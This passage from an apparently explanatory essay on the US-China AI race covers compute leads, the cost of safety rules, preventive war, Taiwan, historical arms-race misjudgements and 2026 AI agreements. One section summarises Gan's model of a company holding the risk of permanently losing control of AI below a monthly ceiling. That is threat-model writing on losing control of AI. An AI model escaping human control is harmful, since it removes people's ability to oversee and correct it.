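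If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a drop in the American compute advantage from 10 to 1 to 9.8 to 1 shortens the American lead by about eight days. The essay contrasts this with large chip sales to China, which could cut the advantage to about 2 to 1. That drop would shorten the lead by 21 months.

The training cost in this estimate now looks much too high. Kaplan's figure of 10²⁶ operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, would take an H100 chip about 70 million hours. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, that would cost $140 million, and $25 million of testing would add 18%. But the estimate is about right for a company's whole budget, because companies spend far more on research and on serving customers than on a final training run. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter, so even $250 million a year for safety rules would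 be less than 1% of its spending.

Besides costing money, delay could shrink the country's lead. If a rule stopped a company from using each new model for a month, even for its own research, the country would lose a month of a seven-month lead. The 1% to 2% estimate covers testing and disclosure, so it does not show that Amodei's slowdown would be cheap.

Parrack argues that the United States could even slow down without falling behind China, because it has about nine times China's compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and can therefore do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could match the Chinese company's research with 29% of its chips. With 57%, it would use twice the Chinese company's compute and work about 1.4 times as fast, leaving 43% of its chips for safety research and customers. Careless speed also causes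 delays, as when OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

These figures depend on China not pooling its chips. If it pooled them, as AI Futures once expected, the leading American company would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, and would need half to two-thirds of its own compute to keep up. The figures also depend on the date, because an American company would have no compute to spare if China caught up in the late 2030s. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, fear of China could become a fair objection to strict safety rules once China solves its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s.

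### Can a slowdown buy enough safety?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that must keep its promises to hold the risk of permanently losing control of AI to about 1% a month and to reach each stage of development no more than 12 months late. The 12-month limit comes from AI Futures, which puts the leading country four to eight months ahead but thinks its rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The model begins when AI has taken over software engineering. At full speed, AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks arrives 18 months later.

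Without better safety methods, the final model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the company would have to halve the risk 5.8 times to meet the limit. If it put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay, so safety research must be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody knows whether it is.

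Gan finds that a company could do safety research first and then follow its original development path. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, so a path that would have taken half of the company's chips takes only an eighth of them if it starts a year later. The company can keep using the rest for safety research or to serve customers. If safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 75% is an illustrative figure from an AI Futures example, not a measurement of the danger.

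Waiting is a small setback only while compute grows at a fast exponential rate. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, a company that started a year late would need 38% of its chips to repeat the path, leaving much less for safety. A pause is therefore less of a setback before compute growth slows than after.

Extra time also does little good by itself. Gan separates the danger of building a stronger model from the danger of having a powerful one in use. A company that slows down without doing more safety research still faces the full danger of building the stronger model, and it faces the danger of having a powerful model in use for longer.

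### Why a closing window can lead to war

A country that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. In a simple version of the theory, p is the country's chance of winning now and q is its chance later. The cost of the war, c, is a share of what it hopes to win. If b is the probability that the decline really happens, the country has a reason to attack when

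b × (p − q) > c

Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but expects only a 10% chance once its rival has AGI, and its losses from the war would equal 30% of the prize's value. It should attack only if it is more than 75% sure that the rival will get AGI and that AGI will shift the odds this much. If the state instead expects its chance of winning to rise, it has a reason to wait.

By this logic, uncertainty about AGI makes a deliberate preventive war less likely. Kreps is more worried about war through miscalculation, which uncertainty makes more likely. If AGI arrives in 2038, governments could spend more than a decade guessing at each other's progress. She proposes a race that is both fast and open, but openness requires rivals to share information that they have reason to hide when the race is close.

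James Fearon, who contributed to the same collection, doubts that AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. If Fearon is right, Aschenbrenner's fear of a decisive first strike is exaggerated, and a country that reaches AGI second can still deter an invasion of its own territory. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

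Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe. Even if AGI could never disarm China, leaders in Beijing might strike first if they feared that it could.

### Taiwan in 2028 and 2038

China claims Taiwan, the home of TSMC's main chip factories, as its own. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were nearing AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became lasting. Bauschard argues that the large lead Americans see as a safety margin could make China think it has little time left to act.

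If AGI arrives in 2028, a Chinese attack on Taiwan in 2027 to cut off chips would probably come too late to slow American AI. American companies would already have most of the chips they needed, and a cut in supply takes 12 to 30 months to affect new models. Sabotaging American data centres would be more direct. China would have a stronger reason to attack Taiwan if it expected American AI to make a later invasion impossible. To expect that, Beijing would have to believe that AGI was close and that AGI would quickly produce better weapons. Nothing in China's main AI plan suggests that it believes either.

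A government that suddenly came to believe AGI would arrive by 2028 would have to fight any war before then with the forces it already had. China's military might be ready to invade Taiwan by that time. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi Jinping had told it to be able to invade by 2027, though he stressed that this did not mean Xi had decided to do so.

If AGI arrives in 2038, China has more reason to wait. It may be making 7 nm chips with its own machines by the mid-2030s, and it has plenty of electricity to run them. The United States would instead be the country under pressure to act before its advantage shrinks. It might be tempted to sabotage Chinese projects around 2030, when its lead in compute could be near its peak.

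A long wait would not make Taiwan safe, however. War would be costly now partly because both countries depend on the island's factories. Once China has good chips of its own and the United States has more factories in Arizona, each would lose less if production in Taiwan stopped, which would lower c in the formula. Politics in Taipei and the ordinary military balance will probably matter more than AI under either timeline.

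### Racing against rivals who were not there

The United States began the Manhattan Project largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission in 1938. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, and in November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because its original reason was gone, but almost nobody else did. In August 1945 the United States used the bombs against Japan, which had no serious prospect of building its own.

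In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew how far behind they were, and this was one of their reasons for putting missiles in Cuba in 1962. An arms race based on a false belief had helped give them a reason to act before they fell further behind.

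Governments can also underestimate a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union, helped by spies in the Manhattan Project, tested one the following month. A government could be just as wrong to assume that China is not racing as to assume that it is.

Satellites corrected the mistaken American belief in a missile gap because missiles are large enough to photograph from orbit. They can also show the size of China's data centres, which is good evidence of how much compute it has in one place, but they cannot show what its researchers have discovered. The United States should therefore look for evidence that China is pooling chips and researchers before starting a crash programme of its own. Once such a programme has a budget and tens of thousands of staff, it may continue even if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

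### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Trump and Xi made their first AI agreements of the year in Washington in September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported the November deadline. The dialogue's name is little evidence of either government's forecast, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

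The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not define it. They also disagreed in public, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

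The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the statement Xi and Joe Biden made in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But more than a week later neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The promise means little without more detail, because a person who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice still counts as "involved".

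In the United States, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The administration wants minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

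The announced terms do not mention a date for AGI or limit how much compute a country may use. A channel for reporting incidents is useful on any timeline, and most useful if a serious accident comes soon. A binding limit would need a way to check compliance, which the September and November announcements did not include. IFP recommends using the dialogue now to start preparing for verification and developing joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. If the preparations began in 2027 and took four years, a limit could first be enforced in 2031.
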